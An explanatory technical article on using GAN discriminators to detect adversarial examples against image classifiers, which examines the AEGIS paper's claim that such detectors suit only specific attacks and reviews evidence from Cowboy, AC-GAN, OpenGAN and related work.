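# GAN discriminators as detectors of adversarial examples, and their limits beyond the attack they were built for

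## Adversarial examples, GANs and the claim at issue

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces imitations of real data, and the discriminator scores how likely an input is to be real. GANs began as a way to generate data, but researchers have also used their discriminators to detect adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier misclassifies it while a person still sees the original content.

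In June 2026, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet of Télécom Paris criticised this line of work in *AEGIS*, the paper that introduces their own detector. They write that discriminator-based detectors generally suit only the specific attacks their designers had in mind, and rarely treat semantic attacks as a category to detect. A semantic attack changes a meaningful property of an image, such as its colour or the pose of an object, instead of adding faint noise to its pixels. The criticism matters in practice because an attacker can choose an attack that the designer didn't expect.

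### How a small change misleads a classifier

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to it, computed for GoogLeNet, an image-classifying neural network. A person still sees the same panda, but the network's classification changes from "panda" to "gibbon", according to a figure caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review. The pattern raises or lowers each number in the image by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

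According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such small changes are enough because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker shifts each of the $n$ input numbers by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Larger images have a larger $n$, so the sum grows more even though the shift per number stays the same. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, so shifts of 0.007 would raise the sum by about $86m$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

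From this argument they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $L$ the loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and $\epsilon$ sets how far every pixel value moves. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A detector that flagged only low-confidence predictions would therefore have missed most of these images.

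FGSM needs a single gradient computation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner point out that its inventors designed it for speed and not to find the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation and takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

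Each step has size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves the image back into the allowed region $x+\mathcal{S}$. For pixel attacks, this usually means that every pixel value must stay within $\epsilon$ of its original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, and PGD has since become a standard hard test for defences. However, the conjecture covers only attacks that stay inside the allowed region. Rotating the picture or sticking a conspicuous patch on a road sign normally takes the image outside it.

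### What detection adds to classification

One way to defend a classifier is to improve it through adversarial training, in which a developer generates attacks while the network trains and teaches it to give the original label anyway. Mądry and colleagues did this with PGD. Their best MNIST network stayed above 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, but accuracy was only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Because a plain classifier cannot decline to answer, the rest of the attacked photographs received a wrong label.

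A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and flags or rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. It doesn't change how the classifier labels inputs, and it doesn't need to work out what the picture really shows. Somebody must then decide what happens to a rejected input. Boughdiri and colleagues describe a scenario in which a slow autonomous shuttle meets a manipulated traffic sign, the system rejects the camera frame, and the shuttle slows down or stops. That is the right reaction to a manipulated sign, but a false alarm would make the shuttle do the same for a genuine one.

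The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Boughdiri and colleagues report that the discriminator in their own system, at the threshold they chose, wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean inputs and caught 89.6% of adversarial ones. If those rates held on a stream of 100,000 images of which 100 were adversarial, the discriminator would raise about 90 correct alarms and about 3,800 false ones. A false positive rate that looks low on a test set with many attacks can therefore still mean that most alarms are false where attacks are rare.

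Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs, so any single pair of detection and false positive rates depends on the threshold the designer chose. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector at 90% ranks the clean input as more suspicious in one pair out of ten. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not determine the false positive rate at the threshold an operator uses. It also depends on the attacks tested, so a detector's AUROC against FGSM can differ greatly from its AUROC against rotated images.

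### Two networks in competition

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN by comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters who try to pass fake currency, and the discriminator to the police who try to spot it. Each round of training gives the discriminator a labeled mixture of real and generated images and adjusts it to separate them better. The generator turns random numbers into images, and training adjusts it so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

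The generator has no direct access to real images. It learns only through its interaction with the discriminator, as *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the method, explains. If training went perfectly, the imitations would match the real data so well that the discriminator could do no better than score every input one half.

GAN training was meant to produce a generator, and the discriminator was a by-product. The discriminator interested people who wanted a detector because it is trained to separate real data from imitations, and an adversarial example is, loosely speaking, an imitation too. But the two kinds of imitation differ in a way that matters, because an ordinary GAN's fakes come from a generator trained to produce convincing images, while an attacker starts from a real image and changes it just enough to make a classifier err.

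### The claim and its citations

The criticism stands in a short passage of the AEGIS paper's survey of related work. After describing several uses of GAN discriminators, Boughdiri and colleagues conclude that existing approaches are "generally designed for specific attack scenarios" and that few of them make it a stated aim to recognise semantic types of attack. Readers are likely to take three things from this:

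- The design claim: researchers build discriminator-based detectors for specific attacks.
- The transfer claim: such detectors therefore work poorly against attacks they were not built for.
- The category claim: such detectors rarely treat semantic types of attack as something to detect in their own right.

The passage contains the design claim and the category claim but not the transfer claim, which is the one people usually infer and the one with practical consequences. The paper's introduction comes closer to the transfer claim with a remark that most existing defences often fail to generalise across different kinds of attack, but that remark is about defences in general, not discriminators specifically.

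Building a detector for one attack does not by itself mean that it will fail against others. Mądry and colleagues found that classifiers they had trained against PGD alone also withstood a wide range of other attacks, although their result concerns classifiers and small pixel changes, and a detector may behave differently. A detector trained without any attacks may still miss some of them.

The passage cites four works in support, but judging by their titles and subjects, none tests whether a discriminator-based detector also works on new attacks.

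*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents AdvGAN, a method for making attacks, in which the discriminator keeps the altered images realistic. Boughdiri and colleagues describe that role correctly in the passage itself, which makes AdvGAN an odd example of a discriminator used as a detector. Xiao, Li and colleagues do test AdvGAN against defended classifiers, but those tests measure how often the attack succeeds.

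The next citation, to *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), is harder to explain. The passage cites it to support a statement that class-conditional GANs (GANs that take account of the class of object in an image) improve discrimination, but the paper's method uses neither a generator nor a discriminator. It prepares a classifier before its main training by making several altered versions of each image, some with adversarial changes, and training a network to represent the versions alike. After further training, the classifier labelled 52.82% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 49.83% for the best earlier method of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of attack not used in training and found an average gain of 2.42% over that earlier method. This is the closest result to a transfer test in the AdvGAN and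 pre-training papers, but it measures how well a classifier labels images, not how well a detector flags them.

The other two works date from 2025. The title of the first, which introduces GEUN, describes a "GAN-enabled U-shaped network for adversarial attack generation" for unmanned vehicles, so it too appears to be about producing attacks. The second, FSD-GAN, detects face swaps, according to its title. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's, usually to deceive human viewers, whereas an adversarial example makes a machine err while a person still sees the original content. Boughdiri and colleagues cover both with the phrase "manipulated content".

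The AEGIS paper's own experiments do not supply the missing evidence. The paper compares its system with earlier methods only qualitatively, in a table of each method's capabilities that omits all four cited works. The table does list Defense-GAN, but that system uses a GAN to reconstruct a suspicious image and does not rely on a discriminator's score to flag it.

The design claim could still be correct despite its poor references. At least one paper that the AEGIS paper does not cite is a better example than any of the four. *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (2021) describes a system called ATGAN that uses PGD as its only built-in attacker during training. The generator learns to map the attacked images back towards clean ones. The discriminator learns to separate the PGD examples from their clean counterparts and to classify the object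 in the picture. This one system shows that such designs exist, but it is not enough to support the word "generally" in the claim.

ATGAN also shows why the transfer claim needs its own evidence. Knowing how its discriminator was trained is not enough to predict how it would score a rotated or recoloured image, so its scores on such images have to be measured. A proper test takes a detector built for one attack, tests it on another, and reports either the AUROC or the false positive rate and the share of attacks caught, for both attacks. Much of the published evidence of this kind comes from detectors that are not GAN discriminators, and it applies to discriminators only to the extent that both kinds of detector fail for the same reasons.

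## What a discriminator's score measures

A discriminator gives each input a number between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the probability that the input is real. But the number also depends on the fakes in the discriminator's training data, so two discriminators trained on the same photographs but different fakes can score the same picture very differently.

### The optimal discriminator

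In the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest between the two networks as a single objective:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of clean data, $z$ is the random numbers that the generator $G$ turns into a fake $G(z)$, $D(x)$ is the discriminator's score for an input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first average is highest when real data score close to 1, and the second is highest when fakes score close to 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

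Now hold the generator fixed and call the distribution of its fakes $q$. Written as an integral, the objective becomes

$$V = \int \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

If the discriminator can be any function at all, its score at one point places no restriction on its score at another, so one can maximise the bracket separately for each $x$. Write $a$ for $p(x)$, $b$ for $q(x)$ and $y$ for the score. The derivative of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative, so this point is a maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

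$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The score compares how common inputs like $x$ are among the clean data and among the fakes. A score of 0.9 means they are nine times as common among the clean data, though they may still be very rare in both. An ordinary photograph can score 0.1 if the generator produces pictures like it nine times as often as they appear in the clean data.

The fakes in the derivation need not come from a generator. They can be adversarial examples, in which case $q$ is the distribution of examples the attack produces. The formula assumes equal numbers of clean and fake examples, so the score is not the probability that a given input is adversarial. Where attacks are rare, an input with a low score may still be much more likely to be clean than adversarial.

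The formula also shows that the discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN is useless as a detector, because $q$ then equals $p$ and every input scores 1/2. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $q = p$ is the game's only solution. When the discriminator is $D^*$, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only if they are identical, so the generator can do no better than match the data.

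The formula gives no score for inputs that occur neither among the clean data nor among the fakes. For these inputs, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are both zero, so the bracket is zero whatever the score, and training does not directly constrain the score. A real network still outputs a number, but that number depends on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and what it learned from other inputs. For an ordinary GAN, many adversarial examples may be inputs of this kind, since a photograph with a computed noise pattern is neither a clean photograph nor a typical product of the generator.

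In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) trained a GAN on points from two separate clusters and mapped the discriminator's scores over the whole plane. High scores appeared to extend into regions that held neither real nor generated points.

In practice, training only approximates the optimal discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one update of the discriminator with one of the generator, so the generator kept changing before the discriminator could reach the optimum for it. They also trained on a finite set of images. The formula is best read as the direction in which training pushes the score.

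### A worked example with three traces

Suppose every input shows faint noise, slight warping, or neither, but never both. Clean photographs occasionally show noise from a poor sensor or warping from a lens. Attack A mostly adds noise, and attack B mostly warps the image. The shares below are invented.

| Source | No trace | Noise | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attack A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
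| Attack B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

A designer trains a discriminator to separate clean data from attack A. Inputs with no trace of noise or warping make up 90% of clean data and 5% of attack A, so their optimal score is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95. Noisy inputs score 0.02, and warped inputs score 0.62 because warping is slightly more common in clean data than in attack A. A system that flags every score under 0.5 therefore flags only the noisy inputs. It catches 90% of attack A and wrongly flags 2% of clean inputs, but it catches only 2% of attack B.

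The designer can instead train on an equal mix of both attacks. The fakes then have shares of 0.075, 0.46 and 0.465, and the scores become 0.92, 0.04 and 0.15. The system now flags both noise and warping, so it catches 95% of attack A and 90% of attack B. But it also flags 10% of clean inputs, because it now flags every photograph that a lens has warped. The clean data have not changed, so the fivefold rise in false alarms comes entirely from the change of fakes.

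The first detector fails partly because of its threshold. It ranks warped inputs as more suspicious than inputs without a trace, scoring them 0.62 and 0.95 respectively. With a threshold of 0.7, it would flag both noise and warping, as the detector for the mix does. Its AUROC against attack B is 89%, even though it catches only 2% of attack B at a threshold of 0.5. Reporting only the detection rate at a fixed threshold can therefore make a detector seem to transfer worse than its ranking indicates.

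But the ranking was useful only because attack A happened to leave warping in 5% of its images. If it had warped only 0.1% and added noise to 94.9%, a warped input would have scored 0.99, higher than an input without any trace. The AUROC against attack B would have dropped from 89% to 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, even though attack B was unchanged. A rare side effect of the training attack can therefore determine whether the detector is useful against another attack.

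### Detectors trained with attacks and without them

The designer of an attack-trained detector chooses its fakes by choosing the attacks. One such detector is the discriminator in AEGIS, which Boughdiri and colleagues trained to sort images into six classes, one for clean images and five for types of attack (FGSM, PGD, patches, and two types they call functional and geometric). Another is ATGAN, whose only built-in attacker is PGD.

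Even with a single type of attack, the designer must decide how strong the training examples should be. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) report that plain training on time series, such as sensor readings, typically gives a weak discriminator because the examples do not cover attacks of different strengths and numbers of steps. They therefore start with strong attacks, which are easy to recognise, and weaken them by a fifth at a time until the discriminator's accuracy falls to 90%. Their discriminator is trained without a generator, so it is effectively an ordinary classifier.

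A common concern is that detectors trained on known attacks will miss new ones. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) gives this as a reason to train without attack examples. A detector trained only on clean data learns what normal data look like and treats any input that departs far enough from them as suspicious.

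Discriminators trained only on clean data are the main objection to the claim that discriminator-based detectors are designed for a specific attack. It is hard to argue that a detector was built for one attack if its designer used none in training. Several such detectors exist, so the claim is false if it is meant to cover every discriminator-based detector. But Boughdiri and colleagues write "generally", which allows exceptions.

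The objection is also weaker than it might seem, because a GAN's discriminator always trains against some fakes, and if the designer doesn't supply them, the generator does. In the example with three traces, if an imperfect generator leaves noise in 25% of its images, warping in 5%, and no trace in the other 70%, the optimal scores are 0.07 for noise, 0.62 for warping and 0.56 for no trace. With a threshold of 0.5, this clean-trained detector flags exactly the same inputs as the detector for attack A did, and it misses 98% of attack B. Nobody designed it for noise attacks, but it suits them because noise happened to be the generator's most conspicuous fault. Whether a clean-trained discriminator works against many attacks therefore has to be tested by experiment.

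### An unmodified discriminator

Santhanam and Grnarova tried the simplest design in 2018. They trained an ordinary GAN on clean images, kept its discriminator and treated low scores as a sign of an attack. They knew of no earlier work that had used an unmodified discriminator this way. Their system, Cowboy, assumes that clean images score close to 1 and that common attacks push the score far below 1. They argue that training ensures the first assumption, because low scores on real images raise the discriminator's loss. The second assumption needed an experiment, because the test on two clusters had shown that some inputs far from the data can also score high.

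They ran five attacks on each of four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The attacks were FGSM, PGD, a version of FGSM repeated in small steps, another that adds momentum to those steps, and one that moves the image in the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. In all twenty combinations, the attacked images tended to score lower than the clean ones. Images from attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more also tended to score lower.

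This is evidence that a clean-trained discriminator can respond to attacks that were not used in its training. It is much less clear how well it would work as a detector, because Santhanam and Grnarova plot the score distributions but give no AUROC, detection rate or false positive rate. Two distributions can have clearly different averages and still overlap so much that no threshold separates them. Some clean CIFAR-10 photographs also received low scores, and the ones shown in the paper tend to contain patches and unnatural-looking artefacts.

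The paper's accuracy figures are for a second step, which cleans a suspicious image before the classifier labels it. Cowboy searches for a generated image that resembles the input and scores well with the discriminator, then passes that image to the classifier in place of the input. Against PGD on MNIST, cleaning raised accuracy from 2% to 81%, compared with 97% on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 6% to 53%, compared with 78% on unattacked images. Against the attack that repeats FGSM, accuracy on MNIST rose only from 2% to 15%. Cleaning lowered accuracy in one case, from 50% to 34% against the sensitivity-based attack on Fashion-MNIST.

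The discriminator seems to help here. Defense-GAN, which cleans images with only a generator, reached 74% against PGD on MNIST. But all of these figures also depend on the generator, so they don't measure the discriminator's detection rate.

Cowboy also depends on attacks more than its training suggests, because adversarial examples are used to set its threshold. Santhanam and Grnarova propose generating these examples with any convenient attack, such as FGSM, and using their average score as the threshold. If the scores spread evenly around the average, about half of the FGSM examples would score above the threshold and go undetected. Santhanam and Grnarova justify using a single attack by arguing that different attacks that move images to the same region will receive similar scores. That is true, but attacks A and B in the example with three traces move images to different regions. All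 five attacks in the Cowboy experiments make small changes to pixel values, so we cannot tell from the results how the discriminator would score a warped or recoloured image.

### Adding the predicted class

Wang and colleagues observed that ordinary GAN discriminators often miss the small changes in an attacked image. Their detector therefore also uses the label that the victim classifier gives to the image. An attack that changes the label but leaves the picture looking much the same should create a mismatch between label and image.

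They used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, and trained it on clean images only. Its generator receives a class along with the random numbers and draws an image of that class. Its discriminator has two outputs, the usual score $D(x)$ and a probability $p_D(c\mid x)$ for each class $c$. If $\hat{c}$ is the class that the victim classifier predicts, the detector can draw on three statistics:

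$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = p_D(\hat{c}\mid x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \lVert x - G(z\mid\hat{c})\rVert^2$$

Consider a handwritten 6 that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels it 7. $S_R$ measures how real the picture looks. $S_C$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to 7, which should be low. $S_g$ is the smallest squared difference between the picture and anything the generator can draw as a 7, which should be large. Wang and colleagues tested one detector that uses only the generator's statistic, one that uses all three, and one that uses only the discriminator and combines its outputs as

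$$S_d = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat{c}\mid x)$$

They ran the detectors against FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. The high-confidence version of CW continues searching until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability above 90%. They measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, up to a false positive rate of 20%, because a detector with more false alarms is of little practical interest. The maximum area is 0.2, so dividing a result by 0.2 gives the average share of attacks detected over that range. Guessing would give 10%. The table shows the converted results for high-confidence CW, including those for f-AnoGAN, an earlier GAN-based detector that does not take classes into account.

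| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 96% | 94% | 77% |
| Generator only | 76% | 9% | – |
| All three statistics | 96% | 90% | – |
| f-AnoGAN | 49% | 29% | 29% |

The discriminator-only detector did nearly as well against FGSM, with 93%, 91% and 75%. These are strong results for a detector trained on clean images, although they fell noticeably on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 object classes instead of ten. The generator's statistic failed on CIFAR-10 because the generator could not reproduce even clean photographs accurately. Computing it also took about 13 seconds per image, compared with 2 milliseconds for the discriminator, because each score requires a new search for the best $z$.

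Wang and colleagues present this as a success for class-aware GANs, and the comparison with f-AnoGAN supports them. The contribution of the real-or-fake score is less clear, because the main results give the discriminator's two outputs only in combination. Another of their experiments suggests that much of the detection came from the class output. Among the high-confidence CW images that the detector caught on CIFAR-10, the discriminator ranked the original class as most probable in 83% of cases. For those images its prediction differed from the victim classifier's, which alone would lower $S_C$. A second classifier without any generator might have caught many of the same attacks.

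Unlike Cowboy, the AC-GAN detector doesn't need adversarial examples to set its threshold. An operator chooses a tolerable false alarm rate and uses clean data to find the threshold that gives it. Most of the experiments assume that the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. When Wang and colleagues let the attacker know both and put no limit on the size of the change, the attacker could make every image fool the classifier and evade the detector.

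### One discriminator per digit

Another way to take the class into account is to train a separate discriminator for each one. Smutny (2025) did this for the ten digits of MNIST to find poisoned training data, images that an attacker alters or mislabels so that a classifier learns the wrong thing. Adversarial examples, as the term is used here, target a classifier that is already trained. The discriminator's task is similar, though, because it must again tell altered images from clean ones.

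Each discriminator trained on 1,000 clean images of its own digit, along with a generator's imitations of them. Smutny then set the threshold at the average score of a separate batch of clean images and tested the discriminator on 2,000 images of its digit, half of them altered. All ten discriminators detected every altered image once the size of the change, $\epsilon$, reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. FGSM changes of about that size misled a classifier on nearly 90% of MNIST digits in the 2014 experiments. Much smaller changes can still do harm in training data. In Smutny's tests, even poison with a magnitude of 0.01 raised the attack's success rate.

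The 100% figure also depends on a very strict threshold. If clean scores spread evenly around their average, a threshold at the average flags about half of all clean images. Smutny accepts frequent false alarms because a person can review the flagged images before training begins, and missing a poisoned image does more harm. Rejecting half of all genuine traffic signs would be unacceptable in a classifier that labels them as a vehicle approaches.

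A further test used unaltered, mislabelled digits. Each discriminator scored 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 of the others. The discriminator for 0 separated the two groups clearly, and most of the rest separated their own digit from at least the majority of the others. The discriminator for 4, however, scored 1s and 9s higher than 4s. The formula for the optimal discriminator helps to explain this. That network was trained on 4s and imitations of 4s, so nothing in training directly penalised a high score for a 9. The network had learned what separates a real 4 from a poor imitation, and a cleanly written 9 may well have more of those features than many real 4s.

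Smutny also reports that with the usual final step, which squeezes the output to between 0 and 1, the discriminator often gave 0.99 to most images, whether or not their labels were correct. Smutny removed that step so that the scores would spread out enough to set a threshold. The resulting scores are no longer probabilities, but a detector only needs them to rank images correctly.

### Discriminators that work for the attacker

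A discriminator can also help to produce attacks, as it does in AdvGAN, which the AEGIS paper cites in its criticism of discriminator-based detectors. Xiao and colleagues built AdvGAN in 2018 around a generator that takes a clean image $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$. The discriminator tries to tell the altered image $x + G(x)$ from a clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big)$$

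The generator minimises this loss together with two others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the victim classifier gives the label that the attacker wants. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ is zero until the change to the image exceeds a chosen size, and then it grows. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the loss terms. During training, the discriminator rejects altered images that look artificial, and the generator learns to avoid the features that led to their rejection. After training, the attacker needs only the generator, which can produce 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds.

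The discriminator made the attack more effective as well as more realistic. On MNIST, with the same limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cautions that the adversarial training in these experiments used only FGSM examples, so AdvGAN's success against defended classifiers may not extend to other defences. The attack was indeed much less successful against the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, which still labelled 88.93% of the altered digits correctly.

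The discriminator from such a system is a poor candidate for a detector, at least against the attack it helped to create. It trains on adversarial examples, but the generator that produces them is trained to fool the discriminator. If the generator succeeds completely, the discriminator gives both altered and clean images a score of 1/2.

Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, adapted AdvGAN++, a successor to AdvGAN, so that people could alter their photographs before posting them to prevent face recognition systems from matching them. The discriminator gave a probability of about 0.5 to every image they tested, altered or not. They concluded that it had not learned to detect altered images and so could not have helped train the generator to hide its changes.

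A score of 0.5 for every image has two possible explanations. The generator may have reached the ideal state, in which its images match the real ones, or the discriminator may have learned nothing, since 0.5 is also the best constant answer when half the examples are fake. The second explanation seems more likely here, because Merrigan and Smeaton describe serious instability in training, and some of their altered faces contained visible artefacts that a working discriminator should have detected. In either case, the score can't be used to detect altered images.

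They then trained the system without a discriminator. They report that the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the face recognition system used in training, with or without the discriminator, and that removing it cut training time from 20 to 15 minutes per pass through the data. But the discriminator may have helped the attack withstand a simple defence. When the images were slightly blurred, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the discriminator and only 59% without it.

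To avoid a discriminator that learns nothing, Sokerin and colleagues first train it on ordinary attacks and freeze it. They then build an attack that must get past both the classifier and the discriminator. The same network can therefore help a defender detect attacks or an attacker design them.

### Choosing when to stop training

If a perfect GAN leaves a useless discriminator, a detector has to come from an earlier point in training. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) investigated how to find that point. Their task was open-set recognition, in which a system must flag images of classes absent from its training data. These images are ordinary photographs or digits with no attacker involved, so the results bear on adversarial examples only by analogy, although they do concern actual GAN discriminators.

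Earlier researchers had found that GAN discriminators did poorly at recognising unfamiliar classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes GAN-based methods as unstable when the training data contain only normal examples. Kong and Ramanan trained ordinary GANs for 50 passes through the data and saved the discriminator along the way. The last version and the one with the lowest training error both failed as detectors, but some intermediate versions worked very well. A discriminator's skill at telling real images from generated ones did not correlate with its skill at recognising unfamiliar classes, so they could not use the training data alone to choose which version to keep.

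They solved this by testing the saved versions of the discriminator on a small set of real outliers and keeping the best one. With six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the other four as unfamiliar, the chosen discriminator reached an AUROC of 97.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 normal classes, it reached 79.5%, which rose to 90.7% when the GAN worked on features from a trained classifier instead of on pixels. GAN discriminators may therefore have a poor reputation partly because researchers have often kept the wrong version.

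Santhanam and Grnarova had reported a more reassuring pattern for Cowboy. Against FGSM on SVHN, the discriminator gave attacked images lower average scores from early in training onwards, and the length of training made little difference. Both findings may be right, because the average scores of clean and attacked images can stay apart while the ranking of individual images changes. But the Cowboy result covers only one attack on one dataset, so it would be unwise to assume that the discriminator from the end of training is the best detector.

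The remedy in *OpenGAN* reintroduces examples of what the detector should catch. The discriminator's weights aren't trained on these examples, but the designer uses them to choose which weights to keep. Detectors can therefore be "clean-trained" to different degrees. The AC-GAN detector sets its threshold from clean data, Cowboy sets it with an attack, and *OpenGAN* uses outliers to help choose the whole network.

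So it matters whether the detector still works on outliers that differ from those used to choose it. Kong and Ramanan took Tiny-ImageNet as normal data and four other datasets as outliers, used one of the four at a time for training or selection, and tested on all four. For comparison, they trained a plain binary classifier, with no generator, to separate the normal images from the chosen outliers. When trained with MNIST digits as outliers, it recognised other MNIST digits with an AUROC of 99.9%, but its AUROC on Cityscapes street scenes was 11.3%. It usually ranked the street scenes as more normal than the normal images, the same kind of reversal as in the example with three traces.

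The GAN discriminator that Kong and Ramanan selected with the same MNIST digits scored 91.1% on the street scenes. Over all combinations, the discriminator averaged 95.8%, against 63.4% for the plain classifier. Part of the gap may come from the selection, because they used the last version of the classifier but the best version of the discriminator. The gap was smaller when both worked on a classifier's internal features, where the discriminator scored 98.4% and the plain classifier 91.8%. Selection with one kind of outlier was not always enough. A pixel-based discriminator that they chose with CIFAR-10 images scored only 55.0% on MNIST digits.

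The order reversed in another of their experiments, which involved finding unfamiliar objects, such as pushchairs, in street scenes. The outliers for training and testing came from the same dataset. The GAN discriminator reached an AUROC of 70.9% on internal features, and the plain classifier reached 86.1%. The discriminator did better with outliers from 10 training images, but the classifier did better with 50. Training on real outliers thus helped considerably when the test resembled the training data, but hurt considerably when it did not. Kong and Ramanan got the best result on the street scenes, 88.5%, by training the discriminator on both real outliers and a generator's fakes.

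## What an attack scenario is, and whether detectors carry over

Researchers asked early on whether a detector trained on one attack would catch others. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to an image classifier, trained it on one attack at a time, and reported that the detectors also caught similar and weaker attacks. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017), Gong, Wang and Ku separated clean from adversarial images with over 99% accuracy using a plain binary classifier, but they also reported limits to how well it generalised.

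These findings are compatible because attacks can differ in many ways, and a detector may work despite some differences but not others. We need to know how attacks can vary before we ask whether a detector works on "similar" ones.

### The parts of an attack scenario

An attack scenario is everything a detector's design holds fixed about the attack. It includes the attack method, the kind and size of the change to the input, the victim model, the data, and what the attacker knows.

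The method is the procedure, such as FGSM or PGD, that produces the change. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest region where the classifier gives a different label and stops once it gets there, so its changes are often very small. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and Square, which needs no gradients. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier detectors detect mild attacks such as FGSM reasonably well but do less well on DeepFool and EAD. EAD builds on the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack but measures the size of the change differently.

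The choice of measure matters more than it may seem. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number in an image, two common measures are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 produces a change of size 0.03 under $L_\infty$ and 1.74 under $L_2$. Shifting only the three colour values of one pixel by 0.5 produces a change of size 0.5 under $L_\infty$ and 0.87 under $L_2$. The one-pixel change is 16 times as large as the change to the whole image under $L_\infty$, but only half as large under $L_2$. EAD also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours changing fewer pixels. Two attacks that make "small" changes can thus leave very different traces in an image.

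The victim model matters because an attacker usually computes the change to an image for a particular network, so the same method applied to the same photograph produces a different pattern for another network. The data matter too, since a detector trained on faces has learned what clean faces look like, not clean X-rays.

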